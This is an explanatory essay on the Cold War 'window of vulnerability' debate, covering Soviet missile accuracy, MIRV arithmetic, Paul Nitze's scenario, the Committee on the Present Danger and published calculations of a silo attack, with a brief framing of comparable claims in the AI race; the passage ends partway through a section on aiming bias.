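# The Window of Vulnerability Debate of the 1970s and 1980s and Claims of a Closing Window in the AI Race

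## Missiles, silos and what is meant by a window

In American defense debates of the late 1970s and early 1980s, the "window of vulnerability" meant a period when the Soviet Union would have missiles accurate enough to destroy most of America's land-based nuclear missiles in a surprise attack, and the United States would not yet have a remedy in place. Proponents of the idea expected the window to last through much of the 1980s and concluded that the United States had to rearm quickly. Opponents doubted that the Soviet Union could carry out such an attack, or that it would gain anything by it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue similarly that a country must use its lead in AI before the lead disappears, or stop a rival before the rival pulls ahead.

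### Missiles in silos

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a rocket that carries nuclear warheads from one continent to another. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, gives its flight time as about 30 minutes, and about half that for a missile launched from a submarine. According to Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, the main rocket burns for three to five minutes. A smaller one then makes the last course corrections and releases the warheads, each inside a reentry vehicle that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. The warheads have no power or guidance after release, so any error in their speed or direction at that point goes uncorrected for the rest of a flight that may cover 10,000 kilometers.

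The American ICBMs at issue, mostly Minuteman missiles, stood in vertical underground silos of reinforced concrete. Engineers measure a silo's hardness by the overpressure it can withstand, meaning the pressure above that of the surrounding air. The usual estimate for a Minuteman silo was 2,000 pounds per square inch. According to Bunn and Tsipis, a half-megaton warhead, the size carried by the most accurate Soviet multiple-warhead missiles, had to explode within roughly 300 meters of such a silo to destroy the missile inside. Because a miss of 300 meters can make an attack on a silo fail, though it makes little difference to an attack on a city, the debate about Soviet power came to center on the accuracy of Soviet guidance systems.

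The standard measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads fall. American analysts estimated the CEP of one modern Soviet missile, the SS-19, at 250 meters, which would put somewhat more than half of its warheads within 300 meters of the aim point. Analysts calculate the chance of destroying a silo from the CEP, the warhead's explosive power and the silo's hardness. The Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency, centers the circle on the target in its *Acronyms and Glossary* (1981), while Bunn and Tsipis center it on the average point of impact. The two circles coincide only if the warheads scatter evenly around the target. If the warheads tend to land to one side of it, a missile can have a small CEP by the second definition and still miss.

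### Why multiple warheads favor the side that strikes first

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's weapons rather than its cities. In the 1960s, when each ICBM carried one warhead, a counterforce attack on silos was a poor trade. Some missiles fail and some miss, so a planner would want to aim two warheads at each silo, and the attacker would use up two missiles to destroy one.

MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) reversed this. They allow one missile to carry several warheads, each of which can be aimed at a separate target. The United States tested the technology first, in the late 1960s. If a missile with ten warheads attacks silos whose missiles carry three warheads each, and aims two warheads at each silo, it threatens five silos. If all five are destroyed, the defender loses fifteen warheads and the attacker uses ten. If a third of the silos survive, the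 two sides' losses are equal. Bunn and Tsipis call this a "double advantage" because one missile can strike several others, each of which may hold several warheads.

The effect occurs even when the two sides have equal forces. In the table below, each side starts with 100 identical missiles in silos, the attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and every pair of warheads destroys its target. The numbers are idealized, since no real attack would destroy every target.

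| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the defender loses | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 67 | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker disarms itself by using up its missiles on the opponent's, but if each carries three or ten, the side that shoots first ends up with the only ICBMs left, and each side has a reason to fear waiting. Analysts measure this with an exchange ratio, the number of warheads an attacker must use to destroy one of the opponent's. The same arithmetic is also an argument for fewer warheads. In 2010, as von Hippel recounts, the United States decided to cut each Minuteman III from three warheads to one, so that an attacker would have to use more than one warhead, on average, for each one it destroyed.

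The number of warheads a missile can carry depends on its throw-weight, the payload it can deliver to its target. Soviet ICBMs were larger than American ones. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which President Reagan appointed and which is usually called the Scowcroft Commission, put the throw-weight of the Soviet ICBM force at about four times that of the American one. A country can later divide a heavy payload into more warheads, so throw-weight served as a rough guide to how many warheads the Soviet force might eventually carry. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), a study of the Soviet buildup based on Soviet documents, cites American projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The commission counted a little over 5,000 in 1983.

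Many people claimed in the late 1970s that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBM force with as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs, a claim Podvig also cites. The table shows the arithmetic behind such a number. If each of the 210 missiles carries ten warheads, there are 2,100 warheads, or two for each of the roughly 1,050 American silos.

### Retaliation and the triad

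A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to answer it. The answer is called a second strike, and it has to come from weapons that survive the first one. For this reason, among others, the United States spread its strategic weapons over a triad of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. The Scowcroft Commission gave these figures for the two sides in 1983:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
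|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,047 | nearly 1,400 |
| Warheads on ICBMs | about 2,150 | over 5,000 |
| Missile submarines | 34 | 62 |
| Missiles on submarines | 568 | 950 |
| Warheads on submarines | about 5,000 | almost 2,000 |
| Long-range bombers | about 330 | about 150 |

The Soviet Union had most of its missile warheads on land, while the United States had most of its at sea. If the United States had lost every silo, it would still have had thousands of warheads on submarines. Podvig cites an estimate that American submarines and bombers alone could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value.

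The silos mattered because the American weapons that would survive a Soviet attack on them were suited to hitting cities, but much less so to hitting Soviet silos. Submarine-launched missiles of the time were too inaccurate, partly because a submarine's guidance system must first establish where the submarine is and how fast it is moving. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, and other critics of American policy argued that a president left without accurate missiles would not dare to strike Soviet cities, since the Soviet Union would still have enough weapons to destroy American cities. On this view, the land-based missiles could be the weak point of a force that was strong overall.

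One cheap way around the problem was launch under attack, which meant firing the ICBMs on warning, before the incoming warheads arrived. The attacker would then hit empty silos. But a president would have only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

### Vulnerability, opportunity and acting early

A window of vulnerability is a limited period in which a rival is strong enough, relative to one's own side, to gain by attacking or coercing it. A window of opportunity is a limited period in which one's own side holds an advantage that it expects to lose. The two terms often describe the same gap from opposite sides. The strategist Colin Gray wrote in *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1981) that Western analysts who saw a window of vulnerability for the West quickly translated it into a window of opportunity for the Soviet Union. He added that no Soviet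 authority could be cited to support this translation.

Gray also considered what Soviet leaders could expect. ICBMs in silos carried about 30 percent of the payload of American strategic forces, but more than 70 percent of the Soviet payload. The MX, an accurate new American ICBM with ten warheads, was due from 1986 and would eventually threaten nearly all of those Soviet silos. This could have given the Soviet Union a reason to act while it was ahead, but Gray thought its leaders were more likely to regard an attempt to exploit so brief an advantage as reckless. The same forecast of decline can therefore support opposite predictions, and we can't tell which is right by counting warheads.

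States that face a window are tempted to take preventive action, which means acting against a rival now because they expect it to be stronger later. Preemptive action is a response to an attack that a state believes is imminent. The political scientist Jack Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, illustrates the difference with two Israeli air strikes. The 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields was preemptive, while the bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in the early 1980s was preventive because it targeted weapons that Iraq might have had years later. Levy notes that a state that preempts may not have wanted war at all, whereas a state set on prevention would call off its war only in return for enormous concessions.

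In his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, attributes preemptive war to an advantage in moving first and preventive war to shifts in relative power. MIRVed missiles in silos create an advantage in moving first even between equal forces whose balance never changes, whereas the window was a claim about a changing balance. The missile debate involved both, which is one reason it can be hard to follow. Another is that writers on nuclear strategy, including Bunn and Tsipis, often call any disarming first strike "preemptive", whether or not the attacker believes it is about to be hit. Levy considers a situation especially dangerous when both preemptive and preventive motives are present.

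### The five premises of a window claim

A window claim is an argument that a window exists or is coming and that action is therefore urgent. The action need not be an attack. The Americans who warned of a window of vulnerability mostly wanted new missiles, and Levy lists alliances and industrial renewal among the other ways in which a declining state can respond. Whatever the remedy, the person who makes the claim has to establish five premises:

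1. A gap exists. One side really is ahead, by some measure that matters.
2. The gap can be turned into gain. The political scientists' standard illustration is conventional war, and Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, gives numbers for it. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer, a swing from a two-to-one advantage to a two-to-one disadvantage changes little. If one and a half times is enough, the same swing changes everything.
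3. The side that gains would exploit the gap, by attacking or by using the threat of attack to get its way.
4. The gap is temporary. A permanent gap might be worse, but it would give no reason to hurry.
5. The proposed action helps more than it costs, counting the rival's response to it.

These premises resemble the conditions that, in Levy's account, determine the strength of the preventive motive: how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall, how likely it thinks a later war is, and how likely it thinks it could win now with acceptable losses. But Levy's conditions concern what leaders believe, and a government can believe a window claim that is false. Van Evera's lecture notes describe windows as "common in perception, rare in reality".

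The premises can also depend on one another. According to Podvig, proponents of the window of vulnerability expected it to open in the early 1980s, when accurate Soviet missiles would be in place, and to close in the middle or late 1980s, when the United States planned to field its new ones. The closing date therefore depended on the United States adopting the remedy. The argument included no reason to expect the gap to close without new American missiles.

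Each kind of evidence bears on at least one of the five premises, but none settles all five. Intelligence estimates and Soviet records concern the size of the gap. Attack calculations show what a military planner could hope to gain from it, and historical cases show how often states have acted on temporary advantages. In the AI debate, comparisons of American and Chinese AI models help show whether there is a gap and how long it lasts, while strategic models deal mainly with what a rival would do and the sacrifices needed to stop it. Commissions and policy advocates have to weigh all of this evidence together.

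### Terms from the AI debate

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run such models. As with throw-weight, outsiders can estimate compute, and it limits what its owner can build without determining how good the result will be. Export controls are government rules that forbid sales to other countries or require licenses for them, here chiefly sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in practically every field. Some writers expect that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. A government that is ahead and fears being caught sees a window of opportunity, while one that expects a rival to build superintelligence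 first sees a window of vulnerability coming. If the second government sabotaged the rival's data centers for that reason, the sabotage would be preventive.

### The missile debate in outline, 1974 to 1983

- **1974:** The Soviet Union deploys its first MIRVed ICBMs.
- **1976:** Nitze and others found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigns for rearmament. A panel of outside experts known as Team B reviews the intelligence on Soviet forces and reaches more alarming conclusions than the government's own analysts.
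- **October 1977:** The Soviet Union begins flight tests of more accurate versions of its MIRVed missiles. Bunn and Tsipis date the idea of the window from these tests.
- **1979:** The two countries conclude SALT II, an arms control treaty that largely preserves the Soviet lead in ICBM throw-weight.
- **October 1981:** Reagan announces a program to modernize American strategic forces.
- **January 1983:** Reagan asks the Scowcroft Commission to examine the future of the ICBM force.
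- **April 1983:** The commission reports on April 6. In remarks of April 19, published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan endorses its recommendations, which include placing 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and designing a small missile with a single warhead.

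## The argument of Paul Nitze and the Committee on the Present Danger

Paul Nitze had worked on nuclear strategy for thirty years when he became the leading advocate of the view that Soviet missiles endangered the United States. He had run the American study of the bomb damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and drafted NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper that called for a military buildup. From 1969 to 1974 he was a delegate to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. In January 1976 *Foreign Affairs* published his article "Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente". Détente was the easing of tension between the two countries that had begun a few years earlier. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), the record of a congressional hearing, reprints the article and Nitze's reply to a group of scientists at Stanford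 University.

Nitze argued that the talks had not stopped the Soviet Union from pursuing a "theoretical war-winning capability", which it would use to pressure the United States and its allies. He wrote that Americans thought almost exclusively about deterring a nuclear war, while Soviet leaders thought much more about what might happen in one.

### The Nitze scenario

Officials in the Carter administration called the war that Nitze feared "the Nitze Scenario," and the biography *America's Cold Warrior* uses the name as a chapter title. The numbers below come from a letter Nitze sent to Senator Frank Church in September 1979.

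1. The Soviet Union attacks American nuclear forces and spares American cities. The United States loses about 90 percent of its ICBMs, half of its bombers and 35 percent of its submarine-launched missiles.
2. The Soviet Union has used about 35 percent of its ICBM warheads, less than 20 percent of its submarine-launched missiles and none of its bombers. It holds the rest in reserve.
3. The American president is left with weapons fit mainly for hitting cities, and the Soviet Union has already evacuated or sheltered the people who live in its own.
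4. If the president strikes those cities anyway, the Soviet reserve destroys American cities in return.
5. The president therefore has to choose between surrender and mutual ruin.

The title of Nitze's second article on the subject, "Deterring Our Deterrent", describes the fourth step, in which the Soviet reserve would deter the United States from using its own deterrent. The Stanford scientists objected that even an attack limited to military targets might kill 20 million Americans. Nitze thought this made no difference. On the same assumptions, another 90 million would die if the United States retaliated and the Soviet Union then attacked American cities, and he found it "conceivable" that a president would care more about saving those people than about avenging the dead.

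Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, discussed casualty estimates with Nitze in August 1977. Nitze held that a war that killed 100 million Soviet citizens and 70 million Americans was distinctly different from one with the figures reversed. Brown disagreed, and told Carter that the estimates were immensely uncertain in any case. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, accepted in 1978 that the Minuteman missiles were becoming vulnerable but called the Nitze scenarios "highly implausible".

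The political scientist Robert Jervis identified the weak step in the argument in 1980. He argued that a country can profit from striking first only if the war remains counterforce, so that the side with the most missiles left wins without losing its cities. In the scenario, fear that the war will spread to cities paralyzes the president, but the Soviet leaders, who have just fired a large part of their missile force at the United States, trust that it will not. They would also have to trust the president not to launch the ICBMs on warning. Colin Gray wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that this possibility had to disturb the Soviet General Staff. Nitze answered Jervis that Soviet leaders did not see nuclear war the way Americans did.

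### The throw-weight charts

The 1976 article included two charts by T. K. Jones, Nitze's former technical adviser at SALT. Jones estimated each side's total throw-weight for every year from 1960 into the 1980s, converting bombers into an equivalent weight of missiles. He then simulated a war in which the Soviet Union attacked American forces and the United States struck back at Soviet forces, and calculated what each side would have left, its residual potential. Nitze thought this was the right thing to compare because almost all the remaining targets would be soft ones, such as cities, against which accuracy would no longer matter much.

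According to these calculations, the American advantage peaked in about 1964, and the two forces were roughly equal before an attack by 1968. If the Soviet Union had attacked in 1970, it would still have come out well behind. From 1973 it would have come out ahead, and in 1976 the "before" and "after" curves crossed, which meant that the Soviet Union could increase the ratio of its advantage by attacking. By 1977 it would have enough left after the exchange to destroy the nuclear forces of China and of America's European allies, attack the American population, and still have more throw-weight than the United States.

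The crossing of the curves does not prove that the Soviet Union would gain from an attack, because the ratio rises whenever the weaker side loses a larger fraction of its force than the stronger side does. Suppose that the Soviet Union starts with 12 million pounds of throw-weight and the United States with 6 million, a ratio of two to one. If each side loses 3 million pounds in the exchange, the ratio rises to three to one, although the Soviet Union has lost as much as it destroyed. Nitze didn't rely on the ratio alone. His second chart gave the difference in pounds, and he added that a weaker side could still deter an attack despite unfavorable ratios if it had enough warheads left and could control them.

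That concession matters because the United States would still have had thousands of warheads. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who testified alongside Nitze in April 1976, said that each country could kill an enormous number of the other's people regardless of shelters or doctrine. If the remaining targets are cities, it is unclear what a country would do with more weapons than it needs to destroy them. Jan Lodal also disputed the importance of throw-weight in "Assuring Strategic Stability: An Alternative View" (1976), a reply to Nitze. When the Stanford scientists disputed it too, Nitze answered that he had tried a more refined index, based on the number, explosive power and accuracy of warheads, and found the same trend. He had gone over the calculations himself and vouched for them, but readers could not check them because he did not give the full assumptions, partly for secrecy.

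### Pressure without a war

Nitze wrote that Soviet leaders with a war-winning capability might not wish to use it, but that their doctrine would oblige them to exploit it "through political or limited military means". He cited Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, for the idea that an aggressor would rather get what he wants without fighting. Nitze argued that Soviet leaders would take more risks in places such as the Middle East, confident that an American president who had thought through the five steps would back down. He did not predict that the Soviet Union would start a nuclear war, but by his argument the scenario could do harm without taking place, as long as leaders on both sides believed in it.

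His main historical example was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. Nitze supposed that Soviet leaders had asked their generals who would win a nuclear war, were told the United States would, and resolved to reverse that. He admitted that he could not prove this. He had taken part in the American deliberations, and wrote that the Americans put much less weight on their nuclear superiority than on their control of the seas around Cuba. The example therefore depends on what Soviet leaders concluded from the crisis, and Nitze's evidence for that was the buildup that followed.

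More direct evidence about Soviet thinking came from military writings. Richard Pipes, the historian who wrote the 1976 Team B report, published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary* the next year. In Friel's (2012) summary, Pipes argued that the Soviet Union had developed a doctrine for fighting, winning and surviving a nuclear war by the mid-1960s. An article in The Harvard Crimson dates the crucial decision to 1959, when Soviet committees concluded that strategic nuclear weapons had become the decisive instruments of war. A country with such a doctrine would build missiles that could destroy American missiles and so limit the damage to itself, and the Soviet Union was building them.

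Nitze also cited Soviet civil defense. By his figures, the Soviet Union spent about $1 billion a year on civil defense and the United States about $80 million. According to a Soviet manual, evacuation and shelters would hold deaths to 3 or 4 percent of the population even if the United States attacked cities, though Nitze conceded that this might be too optimistic. Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the 1976 hearing, asked whether the program came from a willingness to wage nuclear war or from a fear that American strength made one unavoidable, though either motive would produce much the same shelters and evacuation plans.

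Soviet leaders denied that anyone could win a nuclear war. The Christian Science Monitor's *Whatever Happened to Detente?* quotes a Soviet statement at the first SALT session, in 1969, that starting one would be "tantamount to suicide". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, called such a war "unwinnable" and "madness", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. Raymond Garthoff, who had also taken part in the talks, argued from Soviet military writings that the leadership accepted mutual deterrence. Nitze gave more weight to what Soviet leaders told their own people, and said he had seen no recent statement to an internal audience implying that a nuclear war could not be won.

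Both sides may have been right about the texts they cited. An army can plan to win a war that its government is determined to avoid, and Friel notes that a war-winning doctrine need not mean a planned attack. The scenario required something narrower, that the Soviets believed the Americans would give way, and neither the manuals nor Brezhnev's speeches establish whether they did.

### The Committee on the Present Danger

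The Committee on the Present Danger took its name from a group formed in 1950 to support the recommendations of NSC-68. The Online Archive of California lists meetings from March 1976 and an official founding meeting on October 19. The Committee introduced itself to the press on November 11, nine days after Jimmy Carter won the election. Nelson (1976), writing for the Associated Press, reported that the Committee included cabinet members from four administrations, among them Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, and John Connally, Nixon's treasury secretary. The Committee had raised about $75,000 from 40 contributors and planned to hold conferences, provide speakers and publish pamphlets.

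The Committee's founding statement, "Common Sense and the Common Danger", warned of a Soviet "drive for dominance" based on an unparalleled military buildup, and called for more spending on every part of the armed forces. David Packard, a former deputy secretary of defense, thought an increase of 2 to 4 percent above inflation would be enough, but Nitze thought more was needed. Eugene Rostow, who chaired the executive committee, said Soviet pressure would sooner or later cause a panic that could lead to war.

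An analogy with the 1930s lay behind the campaign, and Rostow made it explicit before the Senate Budget Committee in March 1978. In remarks printed in the Journal of Civil Defense (1978), he compared the government's mood to that of the years when Britain and the United States "hesitated between action and inaction until it was too late". He also quoted the founding statement's forecast that alliances would weaken and that China might turn away from the United States. Nitze's calculations let the Committee go beyond these claims about a general loss of power and warn about a specific type of missile and a specific year.

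### Plains, SALT II and the 1980 election

Nitze, a Democrat, had hoped to serve under Carter. On July 26, 1976, he and other advisers met the candidate in Plains, Georgia. *Notes of a Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records a three-and-a-half-hour session that began with strategic forces. Cyrus Vance, later Carter's secretary of state, said everyone there agreed that American and Soviet strategic forces were roughly equivalent at present. They disagreed about the trend. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, considered the situation "not too bad" and wanted a permanent SALT agreement to keep it from getting worse. He said that new American programs to answer the Soviet ones would mean nothing in military terms.

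Nitze told Carter at a meeting that within ten years the Soviet Union would have a strong advantage in the forces that survived a nuclear exchange. He cited a calculation that by the mid-1980s American retaliation could kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Vance, Brown and others replied that this was a worst case that depended on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defense and American targeting. Carter gave Nitze no post, and Brown later recalled that Carter had cited this meeting as the reason. When Carter chose Warnke as his chief arms negotiator in 1977, Nitze testified fiercely against him and seemed to call himself the better American.

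The quarrel continued over SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Both camps wanted new American weapons. Carter's advisers expected the treaty to help persuade Congress to pay for them, but Nitze expected it to make Congress complacent. He objected that it left Soviet throw-weight alone and allowed the Soviet Union about 300 very large ICBMs of a type the United States did not have. It also permitted each side 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, but the United States could field no more than 550 before the treaty expired at the end of 1985. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration. Nitze saw the invasion as the kind of risk he had predicted the Soviets would take, though historians now tend to attribute it to Soviet fear of losing a neighboring state.

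The treaty debate also produced forecasts of when the danger would come. In December 1978 Nitze said that the balance would be "least favorable to the United States" around 1985. Bundy thought that Minuteman would stop being a secure retaliatory force in less than five years. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg cites a *New York Times* headline of May 1980 about a Soviet nuclear edge that American intelligence expected in the mid-1980s, and Gray's article mentions Henry Kissinger's warning of five to seven perilous years. These forecasts concerned different things, and the choice of measure moved the opening of the window by about five years. According to Jones's charts, the Soviet Union already stood to gain from an exchange in 1976, whereas the silos would become vulnerable only in the early 1980s.

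Ronald Reagan, a member of the Committee, had cited Nitze in his radio talks since 1977 and quoted him in a campaign speech in August 1980: "The Kremlin leaders do not want the war; they want the world". In *Address by Ronald Reagan*, he attributed the Soviet retreat over Cuba to an American strategic superiority of about eight to one, a simpler account than Nitze's own. After Reagan won, many Committee members, including Richard Perle, joined his administration (The New York Sun, *COMMITTEE ON PRESENT DANGER IS BEING REVIVED*). Reagan's October 1981 program included the new missiles and bombers that were supposed to close the window.

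### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Americans had heard similar warnings before. In the mid-1950s officials feared a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in long-range bombers that never appeared. Fears of a "missile gap" followed. In 1957 the Gaither report, which Nitze had helped to write, warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs while American bombers were almost completely vulnerable on their bases. In August 1958 John F. Kennedy told the Senate that the United States was "about to lose the power foundation" of its strategy, in a speech published as Kennedy (1958), *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*. In 1961 and 1962, when the gap was expected, the Soviet Union had fewer than a dozen operational ICBMs.

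Robert H. Johnson compared the window of vulnerability with these episodes in his 1983 article "Periods of Peril". Proxmire had made the same point to Nitze at the 1976 hearing, saying that the country had spent a lot of money to close gaps that were nonexistent or insignificant. Nitze replied that the earlier danger had passed because the United States acted. It had put bombers on alert and missiles in dispersed silos, and had spent about $18 billion a year (in 1974 dollars) on strategic forces between 1956 and 1962, which he considered a bargain.

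His reply is partly right. Bombers parked in the open were vulnerable, and a warning that leads people to remove a danger will look mistaken afterward. But American spending can hardly explain why the Soviet Union had built so few missiles. The Gaither committee was right about a weakness in American forces, but those who warned of the missile gap were wrong about how soon the Soviet Union could exploit it. Both questions came up again in the 1970s, when Nitze could be right that silos were becoming easier to destroy and still be wrong about Soviet missiles or intentions.

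Experts also disagreed about the remedy. Nitze wanted more accurate missiles, new bombers and submarines, and a system that would move ICBMs at random among many shelters, which he priced at about $1.5 billion a year. Richard Garwin, another physicist at the hearing, suggested surrounding each silo with a dense array of thin steel rods that would wreck an incoming warhead before it could explode. The steel would cost about $60,000 per silo. He also proposed rapid-fire guns, though the 1972 treaty on missile defenses appeared to forbid them, and thought they could be in place well before the Soviet Union had an effective force of missiles able to destroy silos. If he was right, the United States could have prevented the window of vulnerability from opening.

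### The claim as five premises

Nitze never set out his case in this form, but in terms of the five premises it comes to this:

1. **A gap exists.** The Soviet Union has more throw-weight, and as its missiles become more accurate it will be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with a fraction of its force.
2. **The gap can be turned into gain.** After such an attack the Soviet Union would have the stronger remaining force, and an American president would have no response that did not bring the destruction of American cities.
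3. **The Soviet Union would exploit it.** Its leaders believe that a nuclear war can be won and would expect the United States to yield in a crisis, so they would take greater risks without having to fire.
4. **The gap is temporary.** It opens by the early 1980s, is at its worst around 1985, and closes once new American weapons are in service.
5. **Rearmament helps more than it costs.** The United States can afford it, and the Soviet Union would respond by moving from large missiles in silos to submarines and mobile missiles, which are less suited to a first strike.

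## Calculations of a Soviet attack on American missile silos

The claim that Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs came from a calculation with four inputs: the accuracy (CEP) and explosive power (yield) of the Soviet warheads, the reliability of the missiles carrying them, and the hardness of the silos. Public estimates of all four existed, so anyone who knew the standard formula could check the figure and see how much it depended on each input.

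### The standard formula

Suppose that warheads aimed at a silo scatter evenly around it in all directions and fall most densely near the center. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. If R equals the CEP, P is 50 percent, as the definition of the CEP requires. If R is twice the CEP, P is 94 percent. The formula treats R as a sharp boundary, so that a warhead landing just inside it always succeeds and one landing just outside always fails.

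A more powerful warhead has a larger R, but R grows only with the cube root of the yield. Doubling R requires eight times the yield, while halving the CEP raises P by the same amount. Better guidance therefore helps an attacker much more than bigger warheads do against a hard target.

Bunn and Tsipis considered an attack on the 1,000 Minuteman silos by 2,000 warheads of about half a megaton each, two for every silo. The formula reproduces their results in three steps:

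1. **One warhead.** R is about 300 meters and the CEP 250 meters, so R/CEP is 1.2 and its square is 1.44. Since 0.5 to the power 1.44 is 0.37, the silo has a 37 percent chance of surviving and a 63 percent chance of being destroyed.
2. **Two warheads.** If the second warhead's error is independent of the first's, the silo survives both with a probability of 0.37 × 0.37, or 14 percent. The attack destroys 86 percent of the silos.
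3. **Two warheads on missiles that sometimes fail.** If 75 percent of the missiles work, each warhead's chance of destroying the silo falls to 0.75 × 0.63, or 47 percent. The silo survives both with a probability of 0.53 × 0.53, or 28 percent, and the attack destroys 72 percent.

The alarming figure of nearly 90 percent comes from the second step, which assumes that every missile works, a reliability no country has ever achieved. The third step's figure of 72 percent falls within the range of 70 to 75 percent that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, gave in 1983.

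### Doubts about the four numbers

Bunn and Tsipis took 72 percent as their starting point and made one number at a time somewhat worse for the attacker.

Bunn and Tsipis began with accuracy, which only flight tests of complete missiles can establish. A missile often cost more than $10 million, so a new American ICBM received only 25 to 30 flight tests at first and five to ten a year after that. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometers, whereas many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000, and almost every source of error changes with distance. They thought the CEP in a real attack could easily be 10 percent larger than the tests suggested, which alone would lower the result from 72 to 66 percent. However, Leitenberg (1985) points out in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that the Soviet Union carried out about ten times as many missile tests a year as the United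 States and fired from operational silos, while the Americans moved their missiles to a test range, so Soviet planners may have known their own missiles better than American planners knew theirs.

If reliability is 10 percent lower than expected, the result is 67 percent. Engineers can test much of a missile on the ground, but an attack would also need several hundred people to do their jobs on time, knowing they were starting a nuclear war. New missiles can also fail in large numbers. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force manager, recalled a meeting in January 1967 at which the head of the Minuteman II program admitted that about 40 percent of the new missiles were out of action. A November 1980 essay on missile accuracy in The New York Review of Books retells the story and attributes the breakdowns to the guidance system.

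Both the power of the warheads and the pressure that an explosion of known power produces close by are uncertain. The United States and the Soviet Union ended their atmospheric tests in the early 1960s, when the hardest targets of interest were about a tenth as hard as later silos, and the tests produced few measurements above 200 pounds per square inch. The Defense Intelligence Agency put the uncertainty in its pressure estimates at 20 percent either way. In its first three tests, a new warhead for the Minuteman III exploded with much less force than its designers had predicted. Bunn and Tsipis combined these uncertainties into a 25 percent shortfall in effective yield, which gives 66 percent. Because the calculation uses the cube root of the yield, this shortfall reduces the attack's effectiveness no more than a 10 percent error in the CEP does.

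Silo hardness may have been the attacker's largest unknown. It depended mostly on the reinforced concrete door, which Soviet engineers could not inspect. Even the Americans had never exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, and relied instead on structural theory and on scale models tested with chemical explosives. If the silos were 20 percent harder than expected, the attack would destroy 68 percent of them.

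### Fratricide

One warhead's explosion can destroy the next warhead or throw it off course, an effect that analysts call fratricide. The second step of the calculation assumes that this does not happen.

If two warheads reach a silo together, radiation from the first to explode destroys the other. If the second comes some seconds later, it meets a fireball and a rising wind strong enough to hold up a two-ton boulder. The explosion also draws thousands of tons of debris into the air. A warhead falls through the cloud at about six kilometers per second, so a collision with a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it. Particles of that size take up to 20 minutes to fall. Finer dust stays up longer and wears away the nose cone unevenly, which makes the warhead less accurate. The silos in a Minuteman field stood about eight kilometers apart, and within ten minutes of an attack the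 clouds would have merged to cover the whole field.

No one has tested fratricide, so Bunn and Tsipis could only estimate its effects roughly. They assumed that the second wave arrived ten minutes after the first, that the cloud destroyed 5 percent of the second wave's warheads, and that the atmospheric part of the aiming error doubled. These assumptions lower the result from 72 to 65 percent.

A ten-minute delay also gives the defender time to act. A missile rises from its silo much more slowly than a warhead falls, so dust does it little harm. With 75 percent reliability, the first wave would leave a quarter of the silos unhit, and their missiles could be launched before the second. The attack would then destroy 56 percent. The attacker could try to prevent the launches by exploding more warheads over the field at intervals, a tactic known as pindown, but this would use up still more of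 its force.

| What goes wrong for the attacker | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond 75 percent reliability | 72% |
| CEP 10 percent larger | 66% |
| Reliability 10 percent lower | 67% |
| Effective yield 25 percent lower | 66% |
| Silos 20 percent harder | 68% |
| Light fratricide | 65% |
| All five at once | 45% |

None of the five setbacks has a dramatic effect alone, but combined they lower the result by 27 percentage points, close to the 28-point sum of their separate effects. The 45 percent figure still assumes that no American missile is launched between the waves.

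Bunn and Tsipis calculated that sending a third warhead to each silo would raise the share of silos destroyed from 45 percent to 57 percent, so the Soviet Union would use 1,000 more warheads to destroy about 250 more American ones. Even the two-warhead attack would use more warheads than it destroyed. The 1,000 silos held 2,100 warheads, and 2,000 Soviet warheads would destroy about 1,500 of them if 72 percent of the silos were lost, or about 950 if 45 percent were.

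### Why bias does not average out

All the figures so far assume that the warheads land in a pattern centered on the silo. If the center is some distance away, that distance is called the bias.

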